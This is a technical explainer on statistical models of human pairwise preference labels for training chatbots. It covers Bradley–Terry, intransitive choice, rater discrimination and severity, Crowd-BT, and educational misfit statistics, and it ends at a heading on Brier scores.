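In the Bradley–Terry model every response has a fixed score, so the rater's underlying preferences are transitive. Her choices can still form loops by chance. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. She picks A over B and B over C 73.1% of the time each, and C over A 11.9% of the time. If her choices are independent, the loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" has a probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%. The opposite loop has a probability of 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, which is also 6.4%. About 12.7% of triads with these scores are therefore circular. The share falls to 2.8% if adjacent scores differ by 2 instead of 1, and it rises to 25% if all three scores are equal.

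Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a loop that is exactly as likely as its reverse, whatever the scores are. The ratio of the two probabilities is the product of three odds, and its logarithm is (s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0, so the ratio is 1. If a rater produces many more loops in one direction than in the other, something other than Bradley–Terry noise must be causing the imbalance.

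Loops that run mostly in one direction may still be just noise. Suppose a rater firmly ranks A above B above C but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, however clear the difference. The loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" takes only one slip, on the A–C pair, and has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The opposite loop takes two slips and has a probability of 0.9%. The first loop is therefore nine times as common as the second, although her preferences are perfectly transitive.

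Repeated pairs help to separate noise from real loops in a rater's preferences. If her error rate is e on every pair, she reverses her choice on a share 2e(1 − e) of the repeats, and a share e(1 − e) of her triads are circular, so circular triads should be about half as common as reversals. In the example, she reverses 18% of her choices and 9% of her triads are circular. If a rater had the same reversal rate but 20% of her triads were circular, a uniform error rate would not explain the result.

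### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Because single choices are noisy, researchers usually define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. Suppose a rater picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. There are three versions of the condition on A and C, known as forms of stochastic transitivity:

- Weak: she picks A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate: she picks A over C at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
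- Strong: she picks A over C at least as often as the larger of the two.

Suppose a rater prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.8. The probability that the rater prefers A to C must then be at least 0.5 under weak stochastic transitivity, 0.6 under moderate and 0.8 under strong. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter because it predicts an exact value. The odds for the first two preferences are 1.5 and 4, and the model multiplies them to give odds of 6 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.857.

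A rater can therefore fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even if her preferences contain no loops. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) cites several experiments in which models of this kind fitted badly, while strong stochastic transitivity usually held. In the paper's example, a car buyer always chooses a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel than the other, and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. The four cars get 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort declines in the same order.

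The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with a probability of 6/8 and car 3 over car 4 with a probability of 5/8. If each car had a single score, the buyer would have to pick car 1 over car 3 with a higher probability than car 2 over car 4. In fact, the buyer picks car 1 over car 3 with a probability of 7/8 and always picks car 2 over car 4, because fuel economy decides that comparison. A rater may treat responses in the same way if a serious factual error decides the choice and a better tone only makes a response more likely to be chosen.

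Shah and colleagues also prove that assuming strong stochastic transitivity helps estimation. From one noisy comparison of each pair, an ideal method could then estimate the whole table of choice probabilities almost as accurately as if a Bradley–Terry-type model were true. Assuming only the weak or moderate form hardly improves the estimates.

### Are people ever intransitive?

Psychologists have argued about this for more than fifty years, mostly using gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce loops with five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each gamble after it raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. The cards gave the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as shaded parts of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small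 differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and pick the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and pick e.

Tversky tried the task on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Each then judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

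A rater could easily follow a similar rule. Suppose response A has two factual errors and a warm tone, B has one error and a neutral tone, and C has no errors and a curt tone. If she thinks a difference of one error is too small to matter, she picks A over B and B over C for their tone, but C over A for its accuracy.

Regenwetter and colleagues dispute the conclusion, arguing that people whose preferences change can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding an intransitive preference. Their example is a professor who teaches in three different buildings during the week and always prefers the nearer meeting place. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. On any given day she ranks the three places by distance, so her preferences that day are transitive.

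They therefore test a different model of transitive preference, called a mixture model, in which the person has a complete ranking at every moment but the ranking may change from one choice to the next. This implies the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, they must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, they also prefer A to C. For up to five items, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities are compatible with a mixture of rankings.

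Tversky's student breaks several of these inequalities. For gambles a, d and e, the left-hand side is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15, or 1.15, which is 0.15 over the limit of 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, that excess is about one standard error and could easily be luck. Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation of the mixture model in only one of the eight students. They also report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's own test in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

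They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of five gambles and again 20 choices per pair. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test rejected the model for 76.6% of data sets generated from probabilities that violate it, so it should have detected most large violations.

In the same experiment, the raw count of loops seems to have measured mainly how noisy each student's choices were. Each set had ten triads repeated twenty times, or 200 triads per student, so random choices would produce 50 loops on average. The students' counts ranged from 0 to 55. The two significant violations came with 29 and 46 loops, but 12 of the sets that passed the test had more than 29.

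A rater who tosses a coin for every choice easily passes the triangle test, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1, so a rater can pass without having any preferences. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used the same model with brain-damaged patients. Its result is harder to interpret because unstable choices satisfy the inequalities more easily than stable ones.

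### Birnbaum's reply

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for Tversky's loops is weak but argues that the triangle inequality can miss real ones. For example, a person might judge three pairs in each of 100 blocks of trials and never be transitive, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 blocks and the reverse in the other 34. The probabilities are then 0.66 for A over B, 0.66 for B over C and 0.34 for A over C. These satisfy the inequality, because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. The professor's choices give almost the same three percentages, so only the pattern of choices within each block distinguishes the two people.

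His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person holds one set of preferences throughout a block, transitive or not, and makes independent errors when reporting them. Each pair appears twice in the block. If the error rate is e, the person reverses a choice with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Once the error rates are known, the researcher can estimate how often each complete pattern of choices, including the two loops, is the person's true preference.

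In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied this method to 327 people, who judged versions of Tversky's gambles with larger prizes. For the three gambles they analysed with it, they estimated that about 1% of people were truly intransitive. Error rates differed greatly between people. In the more reliable group of 183 people, estimated error rates on the ten pairs ranged from 0% to 4%, and 77% of the group showed the same transitive order. In the less reliable group, error rates ranged from 9% to 32%.

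Birnbaum also questions the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' test that a person's choices are independent draws from a fixed mixture. He compared every pair of repetitions in their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, repetitions further apart agreed less. This suggests that the students' preferences shifted gradually during the experiment rather than changing at random from one choice to the next. The true-and-error model handles such shifts better, though it too can go wrong if preferences change within a block.

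One student may be a real exception. On 12 of the 20 repetitions, this person's choices made the same loop through four gambles. Independent choices from changing rankings would produce that loop at most 31.6% of the time. At that rate, the probability of 12 or more occurrences is 0.8%. But there are five ways to choose four gambles out of five, and Birnbaum picked this pattern after seeing the data, so he leaves the question open.

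Later results are mixed. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study failed to find his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways, though such violations are open to the professor objection. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox and found that loops could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice. People seem to be transitive about most gambles, but carefully chosen options can probably lead some people to choose in loops. These results don't settle whether ordinary chatbot responses do the same, because a rater weighs accuracy, tone and length without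 seeing any of them as a number.

### Loops that belong to no one

Pooled labels can form a loop even if every rater has a consistent ranking. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. Ruth's order is A, B, C, Sam's is B, C, A, and Nadia's is C, A, B. Ruth and Nadia prefer A to B, Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Nadia prefer C to A, so each response loses to another by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. The professor's choices have the same structure, with days of the week in place of raters.

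If a developer collects equal numbers of labels for all three pairs, a Bradley–Terry model gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. With labels only for A against B and B against C, the model instead fits a score gap of 0.69 for each pair and predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although two of the three raters prefer C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same paradox to argue that the outcome of RLHF depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

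A more elaborate reward model does not necessarily solve this. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that models with several quality scores usually still combine them into one number, which rules out loops. A model that reads both responses together can represent a loop, but the number of comparisons it needs to rank K responses grows with K². It is also unclear what a developer should do with a loop in the pool, since a majority will prefer some other response to whichever one the chatbot learns to prefer.

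### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and loops

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method known as HodgeRank for measuring how much of a set of comparisons a single ranking can explain. It starts with a number for how strongly one item in each pair beat the other, such as the log-odds. It then uses least squares to find the item scores whose differences best match these numbers. The cyclic part is the remainder that the scores cannot explain.

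Suppose a rater's log-odds are 2 for preferring A to B, 2 for B to C and 1 for A to C (probabilities of 88%, 88% and 73%). The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, which predict log-odds of 1, 1 and 2. The remaining 1, 1 and −1 form a loop in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each by 1. The squares of the original log-odds add up to 9, of which a single ranking accounts for 6, or two thirds, and the loop for 3.

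This example has no majority loop, because A usually beats C. The method still finds a cyclic part because A beats C less often than the 98% expected from the other two results. The size of this part also predicts how strongly loops in individual choices favor one direction. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so with independent choices, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" would occur about 20 times (e³) as often as the reverse.

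When some pairs are missing, HodgeRank splits the cyclic part into two components. One consists of loops within triads, and the other of longer loops with no complete triads inside them, as when raters compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) describes this split for data in which some pairs have more comparisons than others and each participant judges only a few pairs. Chance alone will produce some cyclic part in any finite sample, so its size is meaningful only when compared with the amount that noise around the fitted ranking would produce. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) instead includes the cyclic structure in the statistical model, which can improve the model's predictions.

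HodgeRank does not show what causes the loops. It would find a purely cyclic pattern in the pooled choices of Ruth, Sam and Nadia, and it would find the same pattern if all three had intransitive preferences. Telling these cases apart requires the same rater to judge all three pairs.

### Why preference datasets rarely contain the evidence

Most raters see only two responses to each prompt, so their choices contain no triads. The raters for InstructGPT saw between four and nine responses, but they ranked the responses, and pairs taken from a ranking cannot form a loop.

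Even a very large dataset may be useless for checking whether a rater's choices fit together. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and for these the dataset counts an answer as preferred if it was posted later than another but got a higher vote score. Because vote scores are numbers, these preferences are transitive by construction, even if the voters' own preferences were not.

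Collecting many responses to one prompt helps only if the rater compares enough of them. Pokharel and colleagues note that if a rater sees each pair with probability p, the rater sees all three pairs in a triad with probability p³. A rater who judges 30% of the possible pairs therefore completes only 2.7% of the triads. If the pairs are selected at random, the share of loops among those triads is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads.

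Recent measurements of intransitivity have mostly covered AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for loops in AI evaluators' verdicts on two preference datasets, and Jahan and colleagues tested AI evaluators rather than the human labels they had collected. Pokharel and colleagues had three models choose which homeless households or emergency patients should get priority. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistence, while Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. There seems to be no comparable measurement for people judging chatbot responses. Rates from AI judges are a poor substitute because the models' biases and amounts of noise may differ from people's.

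### What planted triads would cost

A project could test whether a rater's choices fit together by generating three responses to a prompt and showing the rater all three pairs, with plenty of other work in between and the left and right positions randomized. The labels can still be used for training, so the main drawbacks are having to generate a third response and covering a smaller variety of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfit when comparisons from the same prompt were shuffled into the dataset separately, which suggests keeping the three labels in the same training batch.

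Measuring a single rater's consistency takes many comparisons. If 12.7% of a rater's triads are circular, an estimate from 100 triads has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the rater from someone choosing at random, but it requires 300 comparisons, more than the average rater contributed to either HelpSteer2 or MultiPref. Reducing the margin to 2 points would require about 3,200. Pooling results across raters is more realistic. If 40 raters judge ten triads each, the resulting 1,200 comparisons are enough to estimate the group's average rate to within about 3 points, although they provide little information about any one rater.

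Comparing more responses to each prompt saves work. Five responses contain ten triads and need only ten comparisons, whereas ten separate triads need 30. But the ten triads share pairs, so they provide less information than separate ones would. The rater also sees each response four times and may recall earlier choices.

The project must also decide in advance which direction to look for if it wants to test for a particular kind of loop. It could write triads like the earlier one, in which the warmest response has the most errors, and predict that raters will choose by tone when the difference in accuracy is small. At the Bradley–Terry rate, 100 triads would yield about 13 loops, and at least 11 of them would have to go in the predicted direction to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided). Because ordinary slips can also favour one direction, the project would need to show each pair twice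 to estimate the error rates, which doubles the comparisons per triad from three to six. The same triads could also help set raters' pay, since one payment rule for judgements with no known true answer is equivalent to a transitivity test.

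## What "A beat B" can and cannot reveal about a rater

The Bradley–Terry model has a score for every response but no term for the rater, so it treats all raters as interchangeable. A common extension gives each rater a discrimination, γ, which multiplies the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(s(A) − s(B)))

A rater with high discrimination usually picks the better response even when the difference is small. A rater with a discrimination of 0 picks at random, and one with a negative value tends to pick the worse response.

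Ignoring these differences can give misleading results. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, simulated judges with unequal discrimination and fitted the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time. With more data, they contained the true scores even less often, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates stayed biased.

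### Sharp raters and easy pairs

The choice probability depends only on discrimination multiplied by the gap. A rater with a discrimination of 2 judging a pair with a gap of 0.5 picks the better response 73% of the time, as does a rater with a discrimination of 1 judging a pair with a gap of 1. Doubling every rater's discrimination and halving every gap leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the original values from the rescaled ones.

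A single rater's discrimination therefore has no meaning separate from the scores. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Who can we trust?* that with only one judge, the scores absorb it. With several raters, we can estimate the ratio between their discriminations, provided that they judge some of the same pairs. If the sharp rater and the dull rater both judge a pair whose scores differ by 0.5, they pick the better response 73% and 62% of the time, respectively. Their log-odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio would be 2 whatever the gap was.

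When raters share few pairs, assigning pairs at random makes it fairer to compare them. If a manager sends the hard pairs to the experts, the experts will seem less discerning than they are. Random assignment gives every rater about the same mix of easy and hard pairs. But if each pair has only one label and nothing else is known about the responses, there is nothing to check the labels against, so a discerning rater can't be distinguished from one who chooses at random. Repeating some of the pairs would help, because the discerning rater would have a higher retest rate on the same mix.

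The scores of two responses, A and C, are also comparable only if a chain of comparisons links them, such as A with B and B with C. In ordinary preference data, raters never compare responses to different prompts, so the responses form thousands of separate groups. Public leaderboards avoid this by scoring chatbots instead of individual responses, which links comparisons across prompts. But a strong chatbot sometimes writes a bad response, and a rater who correctly rejects it will look less discriminating.

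Even when comparisons link all the items, the scores may not be usable. Chen, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013) that if one group of items never loses to another, raising all of the first group's scores together always improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit. They keep the scores finite by adding an imaginary item that has won once and lost once against every real item.

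Finally, the analyst has to choose a scale. Xu and colleagues set the average score to 0 and the average logarithm of the discriminations to 0, so that a typical rater has a discrimination of 1. Under this rule, if every rater's discrimination doubled, the estimated discriminations would not change. The estimated scores would spread out instead, as if the responses had become easier to tell apart.

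The direction of the scale must also be set. Reversing the sign of every score and every discrimination leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit a ranking and its reverse equally well. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran their model from five random starting points without setting the direction. Two runs apparently produced one order and three produced the reverse. They solved the problem by requiring the discriminations to add up to 1, which assumes that most raters prefer better responses.

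Liu and colleagues used 4,321 votes on 20 chatbots from Arena's public site, cast by the 42 raters with at least 50 votes each. Giving each rater a separate discrimination parameter improved predictions only a little. The chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss rose from 75.0% to 75.8%, with a reported spread of about 0.7 points.

Small samples are probably one reason for the modest gain. Suppose a rater has a discrimination of 1 and every pair has a known gap of 1. An estimate of the rater's discrimination from 75 labels, the average per rater in HelpSteer2, has a margin of error of about 0.5. With 225 labels, as in MultiPref, the margin is about 0.3. Real gaps are unknown and often smaller, which widens the margin.

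### Why severity cancels

Severity is how harsh or lenient a rater is when giving absolute scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) borrows the term from educational testing, where a student's result shouldn't depend on which examiner happened to mark the paper. In the simplest model, a rater's score for a response is its quality minus the rater's severity. The difference between two scores is then

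(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

A rater's leniency does not affect pairwise data. If Tom scores two responses 5 and 4, and Mara, who is one point harsher, scores them 4 and 3, both prefer the first response by one point and would give the same preference label.

The same subtraction removes information about a rater's standards. Suppose Mara thinks in January that both responses are good enough to send to a customer, and in June that neither is, but she prefers the same one both times. Her labels are identical, so they don't show that her standards have changed. To detect the change, a project must also ask an absolute question, such as whether each response is acceptable. The "neither response is valid" option in HelpSteer3-Preference partly serves this purpose, but it does not distinguish a pair with one acceptable response from a pair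 with two.

Severity cancels only if it applies equally to both responses. If Mara is harsher on long responses, her comparisons will favour short ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate such a bias from quality when each response has a fixed length. Suppose A is 100 words longer than B and beats it by a gap of 1. A may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the rater may give A a bonus of 1 for its extra words. If we adjust the quality of every other response for its length in the same way, both explanations fit all the data equally well.

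The solution is to show the same content in a short and a long version. Position bias is easier to estimate because any response can appear on either side. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends including relative length in the Bradley–Terry model along with position. This is possible when the model scores chatbots, because each chatbot writes responses of many lengths. But a chatbot's longer responses may also be better, so the estimated effect of length can still include some of the effect of quality.

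### Ties and strength ratings

A rater who may declare a tie needs a standard for how small a difference is too small to matter. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 to include such a threshold, t:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap − t))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(gap + t))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When two responses are equally good, a rater with a threshold of 0.5 declares a tie 24% of the time, and one with a threshold of 1 does so 46% of the time. The two raters may have the same view of every response and differ only in how readily they pick a winner.

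Discarding ties before comparing raters' accuracy favors raters who call a tie when the responses are close. With a gap of 1, a rater who must always choose picks the better response 73% of the time. A rater who can call ties picks it in 77% of the pairs on which they state a preference if their threshold is 0.5, and in 81% if it is 1.

Forced choice removes the threshold for calling a tie, which makes raters easier to compare. It also records slight preferences that raters might otherwise have reported as ties, but the labels no longer show which choices were close to guesses. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the ties and ranks arguments with an adjusted Bradley–Terry model. Its crowdsourced data has only one rater per pair, so it is hard to tell whether a tie means that the arguments were equally good or that the rater was cautious.

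Strength ratings, such as "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better", add more thresholds of this kind. The categories are ordered, but the distances between them need not be equal. A rater whose threshold for "significantly better" is 1 will use it 73% of the time when the first response leads by 2, while a rater whose threshold is 3 will use it only 27% of the time. A rater's severity about the individual responses cancels out in the comparison, but these thresholds for differences don't.

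These differences affect training. The margin Meta added to the loss for Llama 2 depended partly on who judged the pair, and its filter for Llama 3 keeps more labels from raters who give strong ratings freely. With enough shared pairs, a statistical model can estimate a rater's thresholds separately from their discrimination. Low thresholds and high discrimination both lead to many strong ratings, but a rater with high discrimination also picks the better response more often.

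### Careless raters and undiscerning ones

Chen and colleagues took a different approach to unreliable raters in a model called Crowd-BT. It gives each rater a probability, η, of agreeing with the true preference on a pair. If P is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, the rater picks A with probability

ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With η = 0.5, the rater's labels are random and have no effect on the scores. With η near 0, the rater usually picks the worse response, perhaps because they misread the instructions. The model reverses those labels and uses them.

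This describes carelessness better than a lack of discernment. A rater with η = 0.8 picks the better response 64% of the time when the gap is 1, but never more than 80% of the time, however obvious the difference. A rater with a discrimination of 0.57 also picks it 64% of the time when the gap is 1, but 95% of the time when the gap is 5. To tell these raters apart, a project needs some pairs with an obviously better response. Frequent mistakes on those pairs suggest carelessness, whereas a rater who makes mistakes only on close pairs probably lacks the expertise to see the difference.

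Crowd-BT also needs outside information to distinguish the correct ranking from its reverse. In one simulation, 100 raters agreed with the true order only a third of the time on average. When the model initially treated all raters as perfect, it ordered 11% of the item pairs correctly, so its ranking was mostly reversed. After a rough check of each rater on five pairs with known answers, it ordered 90% correctly.

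The gains on real data were smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. At the best setting for each, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model 68.2%. A model with rater discriminations ordered 68.6% correctly. Each rater gave only about 20 answers, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the raters were perfect, so it had little error to correct.

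In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) found a larger benefit with poor raters. Their model assumes that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. This is equivalent to Crowd-BT with η between 0.5 and 1, so the model can ignore a contrarian rater's labels but not reverse them. It also starts from moderate assumptions about each rater, so a few labels can't produce an extreme estimate.

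They tested it on human comparisons of 28 image-compression systems. To measure stability, they drew thousands of random samples of the raters and checked how often each method found the system at the top of the official leaderboard. With data from unscreened raters, the new model found it in 61% of samples and a similar model without rater quality in 24%. With screened raters, both succeeded in about 99% or more. The agreement of the full ranking with the leaderboard hardly changed in either case, so the benefit was mainly in identifying the winner. (Two of the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis, and the company paid for the data collection.)

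All these models measure a rater against the ranking that the other raters produce. Xu and colleagues warn that discrimination in their model is not a measure of correctness. If most of a pool picks the longer answer regardless of content, an expert like Tom will match the pool about half the time, and the model will score him as if he chose at random. A retest can reveal the mistake, because Tom repeats all his choices. A project should therefore check a rater's retest rate before dropping him or her for low discrimination.

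Some independent evidence suggests that the estimates measure consistency. Qian and colleagues report a strong correlation among AI judges between higher estimated discrimination and less frequent loops in their verdicts. But an AI judge with a consistent bias may also produce few loops.

### Misfit and reliability in education

Schools and exam boards sometimes grade essays by comparative judgement, in which teachers compare the essays two at a time and a Bradley–Terry-type model turns the choices into scores. Two standard statistics, infit and outfit, measure how surprising a rater's choices are under the fitted model. Let x be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of picking A. Then, over all the rater's comparisons,

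outfit = average of (x − p)² / (p(1 − p))

infit = sum of (x − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

Infit and outfit are both close to 1 for a rater who behaves as predicted, but outfit is very sensitive to mistakes on easy pairs. For example, a rater judges 19 close pairs, each with a 60% favourite, and one easy pair with a 98% favourite. The rater picks the favourite in 11 of the close pairs. If the rater also picks the favourite in the easy pair, outfit is 0.97 and infit is 1.01. If not, outfit rises to 3.4 and infit only to 1.2. Because one mistake can raise outfit this much, it makes sense to look at the surprising choices before blaming the rater.

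Infit is closely related to discrimination. On pairs with a gap of 1, the expected infit is 0.65 for a rater with twice the assumed discrimination, 1.54 for one who chooses at random, and 2.7 for one who always picks the weaker response. A low value can simply mean that the rater discriminates better than the rest of the pool. A high value can come from carelessness or unusual taste, and a retest would again help to distinguish them.

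Comparative judgement studies usually summarise the quality of the scores with a number called scale separation reliability:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the estimated scores)

If the scores have a variance of 1.5 and the average squared standard error is 0.3, the reliability is 0.8. This suggests that about 80% of the variation in the scores is real and the rest is estimation error. Reliability describes the scores, not any one rater, and it stays high even if all the raters share a bias.

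Many projects choose each pair adaptively, matching essays that have done about equally well so far, because close contests are more informative. Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, argued that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability. Suppose 64 essays are equally good and the raters toss coins for six rounds. About one essay will win all six comparisons, whether the pairing is random or adaptive. Its opponents would have average records under random pairing, but under adaptive pairing its last opponent had won all five of its earlier comparisons. Beating an opponent with a better record raises an essay's score more, so the winner scores higher under adaptive pairing.

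The scores therefore spread out although the essays are identical, and the top essays are rarely compared with the bottom ones, which might expose the error. If adaptive pairing doubled the variance in the earlier example to 3 without changing the standard errors, reliability would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the raters had not judged any better.

This is a good reason to distrust the coefficient, but adaptive pairing may still produce a better ranking for the same number of labels. Chen and colleagues tested their own adaptive method, which also chooses the rater, against the known reading levels. It achieved 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. Without an answer key, a project can split the raters into two groups, run the pairing separately in each and correlate the two sets of scores. Raters who chose at random would produce a correlation near zero, however widely the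 scores were spread, but two groups with the same bias would still agree.

### Correcting human scores of AI summaries

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a model from educational testing to people's scores of AI-written text. They reanalysed data OpenAI collected for its early RLHF research, in which fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Most of the summaries came from seventeen AI systems. The rest were either written by humans or were simply the first three sentences of the article.

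Their model, the many-facet Rasch model, predicts the log-odds that a rater gives a summary one score and not the next score down:

log-odds = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

The thresholds differ between raters. A rater with widely spaced thresholds mostly uses the middle of the scale, because only a very good or very bad summary gets an extreme score. Estimating each rater's thresholds therefore helps distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids extremes. The sets of summaries that raters score must overlap, since otherwise a harsh rater is indistinguishable from one who was given bad summaries.

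Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. R10, one of the severe raters, used the middle of the scale, while most other raters gave very high scores, especially for accuracy and coherence. Comparing two scores from the same rater helps cancel out that rater's severity, but this works less well when scores cluster at the top of the scale, because a lenient rater who gives two summaries a 7 hides any difference between them.

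The correction changed the ranking of the systems. By average score, the best AI system was T5, a model trained on human-written summaries, followed by another system trained the same way. A system trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

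The explanation is not entirely convincing. The paper reports that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. In that design, a harsh rater lowers every system's average by about the same amount, so severity cannot change the ranking much. But the paper has only 6,312 ratings for 639 articles, or about ten per article, so the data were probably less balanced than this suggests.

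A more serious problem is that the paper fitted a separate model for each system. Each of the 19 models has its own zero point, and the paper describes no step for putting them on a common scale. It also tried a single model with a term for the system, but could not estimate it because of identification problems. The new ranking may therefore partly reflect where each model's zero point fell. Some of the change in ranking also came from switching to a different kind of score, since even a model without rater terms moved one of the human-feedback systems up a place.

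Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept, and it is more persuasive as a way of finding raters who need attention than as a way of correcting the ranking. R10's unusual use of the scale shows in the results for many systems. New raters could test the corrected ranking by comparing summaries from T5 and the human-feedback systems directly, since each rater's severity would then cancel out.

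### Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Researchers often say that people judge more easily and consistently when they compare two items than when they score each one. Aczel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both give this as a reason for using comparisons, but neither study tested it. It could be true because raters differ in severity. If Mara scores response A and Tom scores response B, a one-point difference in harshness can hide a one-point difference in quality. Having either of them compare the two responses avoids this problem.

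The advantage is smaller when the same person scores both responses, because their severity cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This may be why Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose students scored both responses in each pair, found so little difference between the two formats. Direct choices produced slightly more agreement than preferences derived from scores, but also more contradictions (19% of pairs, compared with 14%). The scores produced more ties, which reduced both agreement and contradiction.

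The students' weighted kappa was 0.48 for their individual scores and 0.43 for their choices combined with a strength rating. This seems to favour scoring, but the two figures measure different things. Scores cover responses from terrible to excellent across all the prompts, and large differences are easy to agree on, whereas a comparison concerns only two responses to one prompt. Combining the scores with the choices barely changed agreement, with an alpha of 0.45 across all four judgements of a pair and 0.44 across the two direct choices.

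The study of aesthetic judgements found a clearer advantage for comparisons, which produced individual rankings closer to the group's than scores did. Severity cannot explain this, because subtracting a point from all of one person's scores leaves that person's ranking unchanged. More likely, a rater with only a few scores to choose from gives many items the same score, and a comparison forces the rater to separate them. If so, a finer scale might have helped about as much.

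A fair test of scoring against comparison would also account for time. A rater who scores two responses reads as much text as one who compares them, but provides two numbers instead of one choice. The scores also indicate whether either response is acceptable. If the aim is to rank responses and the raters share little material, comparisons are probably safer because they need no correction for differences in raters' severity. If the same raters score everything, the evidence that comparisons are more reliable is weak, and a project that collects only comparisons has no record of the raters' standards.

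## Calibration and proper scoring of pairwise judgements

A choice between two responses does not record how sure the rater was, so some projects also ask raters for a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a formula for scoring such probabilities in weather forecasts. It also works for raters if the project has an answer to check their probabilities against.

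### The Brier and logarithmic scores

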